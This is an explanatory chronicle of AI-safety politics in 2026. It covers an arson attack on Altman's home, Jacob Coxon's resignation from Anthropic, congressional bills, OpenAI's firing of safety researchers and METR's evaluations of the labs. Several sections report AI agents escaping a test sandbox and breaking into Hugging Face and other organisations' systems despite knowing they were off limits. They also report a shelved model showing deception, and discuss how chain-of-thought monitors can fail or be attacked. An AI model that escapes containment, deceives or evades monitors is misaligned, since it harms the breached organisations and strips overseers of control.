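Before dawn on 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an outer gate. Less than an hour later, according to the authorities, the same man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Nobody was injured. El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026) reports that he faces two state charges of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, and federal charges over a firearm and explosives. Officers say he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of other AI executives, and prosecutors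 quote him on humanity's "impending extinction".

He pleaded not guilty in May. His public defender said that he had been in a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had overcharged him to please a billionaire. She also said he had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger from AI, according to Pulso's *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing.

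Over about two years he had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's Discord server, a chat forum open to anyone, under a name taken from the war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. That is weak evidence that the group influenced him. His connection to the field's ideas is clearer, because he also wrote online about existential risk in the field's vocabulary. He had no known connection to two other people who were arrested within days for shooting at Altman's house.

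PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. It also banned Moreno-Gama from its server, according to Artvoice's *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI With Kerosene And A Hit List* (2026). The ban was a small change, but the clearest in any group's conduct after the attack. PauseAI already forbade its members to do anything illegal, so it didn't need a new rule against violence.

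People in AI safety quickly condemned the attack, but many Reddit and Instagram users were delighted, and some asked how to contribute to a bail fund. Transformer argued that this was a reason to organise, because angry people with a political outlet are less likely to turn to violence. It cited climate campaigners, who spent decades describing a catastrophe without provoking the attacks on oil executives that one might have expected. The comparison is encouraging but inexact, because few climate campaigners told the public that a handful of named companies might kill everyone within a few years.

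## The resignation that reached Congress, September 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code for developers, disclosed that an intruder had got into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the intruder was an AI agent it had been testing. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the agent used two OpenAI models, including an unreleased prototype, to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing software. OpenAI had chosen not to switch on safeguards during the test.

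Hajdari reports in *'A gamble with our lives': Ex-Anthropic researcher warns of AI 'catastrophe'* that Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). After more than twenty years of arguing from thought experiments that a system might escape its makers' control, people in AI safety could now cite the companies' own incident reports.

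Politicians had started to respond well before anyone resigned. In July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a House bill to require independent audits of the largest developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). On 10 August the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson for immediate public hearings with the companies' chief executives. The legislators behind the state AI laws, including Scott Wiener, had called for an industry-wide safety pact. On 3 September Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators, and pause other advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules.

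That July, more than 1,100 people at the leading companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, had also signed an open letter asking the government to back tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. None of this drew nearly as much attention as one junior researcher did on 8 September.

### Four months at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic that day and explained why in a thread on X. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text, and had been a core contributor to OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. He was not on the safety staff, and had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic.

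Coxon wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He said executives toned this down for the press and admitted their fear in private. In his view neither company was acting responsibly, because both were racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt trapped, because they believed less careful developers would take their place if they slowed down. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

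Coxon accused Anthropic of joining the race, not of breaking a particular rule. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but that anyone under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* makes a similar distinction. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake, and he thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

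He also gave up his Anthropic equity, because he left two months before the six-month point when employees' equity starts to vest. He could therefore say that he had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, had risked shares he had already earned in 2024.

Deadline reported nearly 76 million views for the first post in the thread within hours. Axios reported over 115 million on 9 September, and Fortune's reporter gave a figure of over 150 million on the afternoon of 10 September. X counts a view when it shows someone the post, so these figures don't measure how many people read it. Lichtenberg gives much lower figures for two earlier resignation posts, with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's in May 2024 and roughly 1 million in 48 hours for Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026.

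### "Jacob is correct here"

On 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had no plans to leave, wrote on X that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He thought the odds of that in the next ten years were above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

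Hubinger endorsed less than the headlines suggested. He confirmed Coxon's account of what people at the company believed, but he did not agree that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. He said current models posed a relatively low risk and that he was worried about later systems that could improve themselves. The 10% figure is one man's judgement about something that has never happened, so nobody can check it against past cases. The admission that there was no plan is better evidence, because Hubinger was responsible for making one.

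Other insiders explained their concerns. Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior a developer's employees were, the more concerned they tended to be. He said existing methods can nudge a model towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align it. "Insofar as there is a plan", he wrote, it was to make models good enough at alignment work that they could align their successors better than people can align today's models. Paul Christiano, who had run safety at the American government's testing centre, warned of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. OpenAI announced that he was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that an estimated 10% risk of extinction did not seem unreasonable.

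By 10 September two more safety researchers, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind, had left their companies for the outside evaluator METR. "There are no adults in the room," Engels told NBC News.

### Ten days in Washington

Congress was not in session when Coxon posted, and members mostly reacted online and on television. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with the Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require developers to build in a "kill switch" that would let a person shut a system down. Ro Khanna wanted a new federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation. Sanders invited senators to a private briefing with experts. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the warning "scary stuff" on the talk show *The View*.

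Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members calling for urgent action, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, and described them as at the "concepts of a plan" stage. One senior Democrat on a committee, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same member supported a select committee on AI because their own staff would then not have to learn about the subject.

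Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, went beyond issuing a statement. He wrote to Sam Altman that his subcommittee on disaster management was investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. OpenAI had admitted the break-in seven weeks before the resignation. Coxon's thread seems to have made it politically urgent without adding any facts about it.

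Coxon's resignation also sped up the most serious negotiation in the Senate, which the summer's incidents and earlier lobbying had already started. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was writing a bill with Cruz and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, on catastrophic risks such as biological or nuclear weapons. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that sources thought it the only bill with a chance before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it the following week. LaCasse, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says the resignation largely motivated the bill. That can't be true of the bill's origin, because Thune had described it to Reuters in July (The Indian Express, *US lawmakers seek new AI rules*).

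On Saturday 12 September three rival chief executives joined in, each publicly asking for some kind of restraint. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the industry should slow down enough for safety work to keep up, and that the largest companies should be allowed to coordinate. Altman, who had declined to sign a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety". He had already told his staff that the company was open to slowing development. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called for more government oversight.

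On 10 September, President Trump told reporters he had no concerns about extinction and was worried about losing to China. On 14 September, he wrote on his social network that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and said that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way (post linked in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In another post, he called the attempts to curb AI a "SICK conspiracy".

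Trump treated the executives' request as proof of a trick, while some of his opponents saw it as an extraordinary opportunity. Rahm Emanuel, once Barack Obama's chief of staff, told the Associated Press that no industry or chief executive had ever asked him for oversight (Business Standard, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing*, 2026). The request was less unusual than either man suggested, since Altman had asked Congress for regulation in 2023.

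On 15 September people alarmed by AI met in Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on little, both spoke against technology "oligarchs" and called for urgent laws to slow AI down, according to an Economist article in the Hindustan Times. This was a much rougher and more popular kind of politics than the field's early policy work, which had begun with a few fellows in congressional offices. On the same day Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies "building Frankenstein" should stop on their own. To stop together, they would probably need an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce.

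Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders that week for a vote on their bill requiring developers to submit models for government testing. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reports that on 16 September a group from both parties urged House leaders to act on what they called "warning shots" before a true catastrophe. Speaker Johnson did not schedule a vote. He warned that an emergency session would lose the race to China, said the companies should "self-police", and suggested that Trump invite their leaders to a meeting. The House was due to leave at the end of the week for a recess lasting until after the election.

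### Why this one spread

Coxon did not anticipate the reaction to his resignation. People had been issuing warnings for years without them spreading beyond the community. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compares those earlier warnings to matches struck over damp ground. In his account, the ground had dried by September 2026 because of the Hugging Face break-in and a run of startling results from AI in mathematics.

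Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, also puts the break-in first, because it showed an AI system doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. This is a good explanation, but it also applies to the 1,100 people who signed the July letter after the break-in, some of whom were among the most senior in the industry. But they had asked for government support for pacing tools, while Coxon said his colleagues believed their work could kill everyone. He was also one identifiable person who had just quit, which made him easier to interview on television.

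Lichtenberg's explanation is that voters who already resented the industry over data centres were readier to believe the worst of it. Public opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, mainly over concerns such as electricity bills, and by September 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them quickly was not a good thing. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, so his smaller audience fits this account, although his letter was also much vaguer.

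The other possibility Lichtenberg raises is an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In a cascade, people find a claim more plausible the more they hear it, and so they repeat it more. A lucky early boost can start one. Cascades amplify true claims as easily as false ones, so the number of views isn't evidence of whether Coxon was right. The explanation is hard to test, because every viral post looks like a cascade afterwards.

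Hubinger's reply is often listed among the causes, and Forlini thinks it emphasized how serious the message was. But he replied the day after the resignation, which had probably already drawn tens of millions of views. His agreement may explain more of what happened next in Congress, because it ruled out the easiest way to dismiss Coxon, as a junior employee who did not know what his superiors thought.

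There was also some planning. Coxon had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview before he posted, and Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert suspects Coxon told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to amplify the post, which Lambert calls normal practice. Cruz and David Sacks, still an adviser to Trump on technology, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Preparation can't explain the scale of the response, because advocates had also prepared a book, a petition and several marches in the year before, and none of those led a senator to clear their schedule.

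Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Wall Street Journal that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. The field's earlier work in Washington, through fellows, briefings and testimony, had reached committee staff and a few interested members. That work gave Congress some of the people and bills it turned to in September, but if Silverman was right, it had not made most members see the issue as their concern.

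### Receipts and motives

Technology journalists complained first about the lack of detail. Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and said that unless he named specific instances of negligence, nobody could correct them and the fear would produce terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, since everything he revealed about them was already public. Forlini agreed that Coxon had not named a project to shut down, a bill to pass or a leader who should resign.

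The complaint about evidence is fair, because Coxon, unlike Kokotajlo and Leike, gave reporters nothing they could check. Forlini also thought Coxon's lack of detail might help, because other researchers could now speak up without feeling they needed proof.

The complaint that he offered no remedy is weaker, because in the thread he had raised the possibility of agreements among American companies and a temporary ban on making models more capable. On 13 September he went further in an interview on *Meet the Press*, which Mint's *‘They want to slow down’* covers. He wanted Congress to insist that the companies regulate themselves while it worked on a longer-term law. He thought the companies' leaders sincerely wanted to slow down. He said a kill switch would probably work on many systems for now, but not against a swarm of agents that had already spread across the internet by hacking.

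This was an odd remedy from someone who had written five days earlier that neither of his employers was acting responsibly. He could defend it by arguing that companies unable to stop alone might stop together. It was also close to what Johnson and Amodei were proposing, and it did not specify who would check that the companies had kept their word.

Critics who questioned the executives' motives had a stronger case than those who questioned Coxon's. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending so much money. A company that can afford neither to keep racing nor to drop out would benefit from an agreement that also slows all its rivals. The two journalists describe the coordination Amodei wanted as the beginnings of a cartel and want Congress to use existing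 laws.

Conservatives suspected something different. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI policy, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Sacks wanted Anthropic to postpone its share sale until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) describes an October letter in which Senator Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of the sale. The company listed its shares on 19 November. The alarm can't have been mainly good for business, as critics on the left thought, and also mainly bad for investors, as those on the right seemed to think.

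What the companies supported is more informative than guesses about why they spoke. The Economist found in mid-September that no AI company had fully backed any of the big state or federal proposals, apart from Anthropic's support for California's law. On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation that was more specific than anything from his rivals. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its main parts:

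- Companies would assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally.
- Independent testers would examine each model, and the government could block one it judged unsafe.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.

Amodei also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He still thought a full pause was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Casar replied that blog posts were nice but laws were better.

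Some sceptics disputed the danger. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop". He trusted markets, industry cooperation and dealings with government to reduce the harms. He was hardly neutral, because his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who had no such dispute, worried about cyberattacks and disinformation but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone.

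Lambert argues this view most fully. He takes disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure seriously but considers complete extinction too unlikely to discuss. The frightening forecasts depend on AI systems improving AI systems, with each generation speeding up the next. He expects the gains to diminish, because models that are superhuman at mathematics or programming remain poor at other kinds of reasoning and because people still have to decide what to build and how to allocate computing power. He also thinks that staff at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, work in an atmosphere of almost religious intensity that distorts their forecasts. He grants that the same people have repeatedly been right about AI's progress.

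One of his readers replied that the break-in had already shown a serious loss of control without any self-improvement. The agents had known that Hugging Face was off limits but had seldom held back because of it. Lambert had taken comfort in the idea that the agents were roughly trying to do their assigned task. The reader answered that people will eventually give a system a badly worded or malicious instruction, and that a safe system has to cope with it. The exchange does not settle the question of extinction, but it narrows the disagreement to how fast abilities will grow, which people can measure.

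### What was left by December

The alarm lasted beyond the news coverage. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Because the question combined AI with data centres, the result doesn't separate voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of extinction. Polls in September found that about eight in ten Americans supported regulating AI even if that slowed innovation. The polls show that voters had come to care about AI, but not that they had adopted safety researchers' reasons for concern.

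The new majority disagreed about what to do. Hakeem Jeffries, who was due to become Speaker in January, had declined to rule out a select committee on AI, and some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. A separate AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican, had more than two dozen members. They planned to help write bills and act as a rapid-response group when an AI system went wrong.

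By 4 December three serious bills on frontier AI were in circulation, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
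| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, liability for a model's unintended acts, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

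None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, although Republican leaders had tried to block such laws the year before. The bill by Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune, which had looked like the only one with a chance of passing, was not among the three. Trahan had lost her Republican co-author, Obernolte, at least for the time being, because he had not signed on to her changes.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Coxon and the signatories of the July letter wanted. It would let CAISI, the testing centre that Trump had left out of his June order, require companies to keep the growth of their models' abilities within set limits and to maintain human oversight. In effect, CAISI could forbid a company from fully automating its AI research. Most of these powers would take 18 months to come into force, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. That is a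 long delay for people who agree with Coxon, who had told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

The administration had meanwhile become stricter than Trump's posts suggested. A White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. Officials who rejected the talk of extinction had been willing to act on hacking since the spring. But a president can change such a policy as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order, and supporters of a law did not yet have the votes to pass it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats had won, and Trump could veto whatever passed.

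## Dismissals, delayed releases and the independence of outside evaluators, autumn 2026

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved a new model that had done badly in the company's own safety tests and dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Politicians and some chief executives were by then asking for more outside checks on AI companies. But evaluators can only judge what a company shows them, and they learn much of that from employees who feel safe talking to them.

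### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

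OpenAI's executives gave up a launch date because of test results, which is the best public evidence that safety work inside a company can stop a release. Two years earlier, they had routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips.

Still, OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided how much to publish, so outsiders can't tell how bad the model was or whether anyone had argued for releasing it. The company also had business reasons for caution, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier and a second break-in by a newly released model would have been very expensive. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* lists other changes from the same period, including a new system for catching misbehaving agents and tougher guardrails for engineers' tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2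 Astra, in November, so the tests delayed the company by weeks rather than years.

### Three researchers lose their jobs

Korbak worked on safety, and Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on alignment. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on an influential paper about monitoring a model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out while working on a problem. If a model writes that it is about to break a rule, a monitor can catch it. The method stops working if developers build models that reason in a form nobody can read, which researchers call neuralese.

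All three had recently expressed alarm in public, in posts that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Balesni thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Wang wrote that it was hard to overstate the danger of speeding towards AI that improves itself. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

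Soon afterwards OpenAI's head of safety told Korbak the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* reprints his account. Someone told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the company had really fired him for warning, over several months, that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

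OpenAI told Balesni that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, and denied it. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI gave a different explanation for the firings. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It had also told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group.

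That last claim is hard to reconcile with Korbak's account, since he says his contact with METR was the only reason he was given. But his job did not necessarily entitle him to pass on everything METR might have found useful, so OpenAI could have had a valid complaint. To judge it, an outsider would need to see what the researchers sent, the rules that applied at the time and any approvals they had. OpenAI did not publicly identify the information, and Mowshowitz accepts that it may have had legal or ethical reasons not to.

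He also found that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers. They had OpenAI's record in mind, including its 2024 threat to take back the shares of departing employees who would not sign a promise to stay silent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former employee, says the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. These episodes make it easier to believe that OpenAI used a pretext in 2026, but they don't show that it did.

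The three asked OpenAI to keep its recent promise to place outside auditors inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. A research leader replied in a memo to staff that the company "strongly agreed", though agreeing required nothing of OpenAI. The letter's more practical request was for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Such rules would help honest employees whichever side is right about the dismissals.

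The researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. Wang told her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be fired next. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, thought the firings would undermine the new auditors, because auditing depends on employees trusting both the auditors and the executives. Mowshowitz noticed that nobody at OpenAI had commented publicly, but they may have kept quiet out of tact or on a lawyer's advice rather than out of fear.

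OpenAI did not end its relationship with METR. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week project in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. They may have done much of this work before the dismissals, so the publication is better evidence that OpenAI still let METR publish criticism than that OpenAI's staff still felt free to help.

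### An evaluator needs an invitation

METR depends less on AI companies for money than for access to their models. It says on its website that it accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, so it will get nothing from Anthropic's newly rich staff. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it uses a lot of free access to the companies' models for its evaluations and research. It also helped develop the kind of safety policy that many companies have since adopted, so it sometimes judges how well a company follows an idea that was partly METR's.

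Only the companies METR evaluates, not its donors, can give it unreleased models and training records, so it has to accept those companies' terms. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI let METR's team work in its offices for six days. Access was more limited for an October review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact anything in the review or veto its publication, though it did neither.

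METR had much more access to Anthropic that autumn. It spent about eleven weeks using internal data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them. They also conducted about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers helped them collect and analyse data, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of information altogether.

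METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was an index combining many test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was less precise in its overall judgement and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

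In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's investigation into the cause of the speed-up. METR's researchers were confident that it did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, and they attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Staff reported that AI helped them dramatically, but METR warned that such reports are hard to interpret. METR found no obstacle likely to stop further progress within a year, though it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times as new data arrived.

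Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report of about 100 pages that METR sent it. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

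Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drove the speed-up would give rivals "a roadmap" and so increase the danger METR was worried about. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

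His safety argument is reasonable, because a research method that doubles one company's speed could do the same for others. It is also convenient, because the redactions protected Anthropic's lead two weeks before it sold shares to the public. The published conclusion was awkward too, because faster progress both alarms safety researchers and attracts investors.

There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. Its team had not expected a large acceleration, and one member, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR also acknowledged disagreements among its staff and criticised its host.

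The criticism concerned the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A reader of the public version would probably imagine something lower. Anthropic did have an argument for its wording, because it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

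The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for research sped up by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". McCandlish had already promised an update on where the company stood, so METR may have affected the timing or the wording more than the decision.

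Government investigators can act without a company's invitation. Mowshowitz reports that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and that the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into both OpenAI and Anthropic. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the full METR report without giving it to rivals. The White House instead told developers to hire outside auditors by the end of December. An auditor that a company pays and can replace would depend on that company even more than METR does.

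Companies still have legitimate reasons to limit the information evaluators take away, since each additional organisation that holds a company's secrets is another place they can be stolen from. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

### What employees may say

Staff could publish opinions about extinction much more easily than facts about their employers. The largest example is the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that the resulting systems could become too capable for people to understand or control. It said competition kept any single company or country from slowing down alone. It called on the American government to support international work on the technology and institutions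 needed for a coordinated slowdown of automated AI research.

The signatories were asking for a way to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. A treaty on pace, for instance, would need a way to check that all sides complied, and they said the world lacked the tools to do this.

The number of signatures grew quickly. One version of the page lists 1,171, and Nolan (2026) reported over 1,200 on 29 July in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The blogger Willison reported 1,324, and Wang later reported 1,386, which she guessed was 8 to 10% of all employees at the leading companies. That share is hard to interpret because employees who did not sign may have disagreed, been too busy or never seen the letter.

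Signing the letter carried little obvious risk, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, because senior leaders signed it too. They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen. Their signatures show that concern reached the top of these companies, but they make the letter a poor test of whether staff can disagree with their bosses. Some signatories went further in personal comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that no company would leave on its own.

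Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tried to get such views on record by interviewing current and former employees about existential risk. Most who took part were former employees. Mowshowitz says this is because companies discourage current staff from discussing the subject, mainly through cultural pressure but sometimes by withholding permission, and especially at Anthropic. He argues that a company using extinction as advertising would not silence its employees.

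Others had spoken openly while employed, so the pressure seems uneven. Evan Hubinger had publicly backed Jacob Coxon's warning in September without leaving Anthropic. A senior researcher with a public reputation may feel freer to do that than a new engineer. The interviews can't show how common either experience is, because participation was voluntary and those most worried about AI had the most reason to agree to it.

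Employees who resigned no longer needed their employer's permission. Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team at DeepMind was developing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was "already progressing too fast". He had enjoyed the work and liked his colleagues. Like Coxon, he was not a safety researcher, so his departure took effort away from the work he objected to, whereas a safety researcher's resignation leaves a company with fewer people trying to make its products less dangerous.

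Other departures are less informative about safety. OpenAI's head of safety, head of ethics and chief futurist announced their departures in the same week of August as two senior business executives. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the changes mainly to business strategy, as the company tried to catch up with Anthropic in sales to businesses.

### Shares with a market price

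Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November at $83 each. Employees who held shares could now check their value every day. Based on prices reported by Associated Press and Fortune, a holding worth $1 million at the offer price was worth about $1.17 million at the end of the first day, less than $1 million within a week and about $1.45 million by 4 December.

Owning shares in the company gives an employee reasons both to keep quiet and to speak. A warning that frightens investors or brings in strict regulation could reduce the employee's savings and those of their colleagues. Someone who leaves early may also forfeit shares that have not yet vested, as Coxon did. But an employee who has sold enough shares no longer needs the job and can afford to resign and hire a lawyer. Newly listed companies usually make staff wait some months before selling, so the pressure to keep quiet is likely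 to come first.

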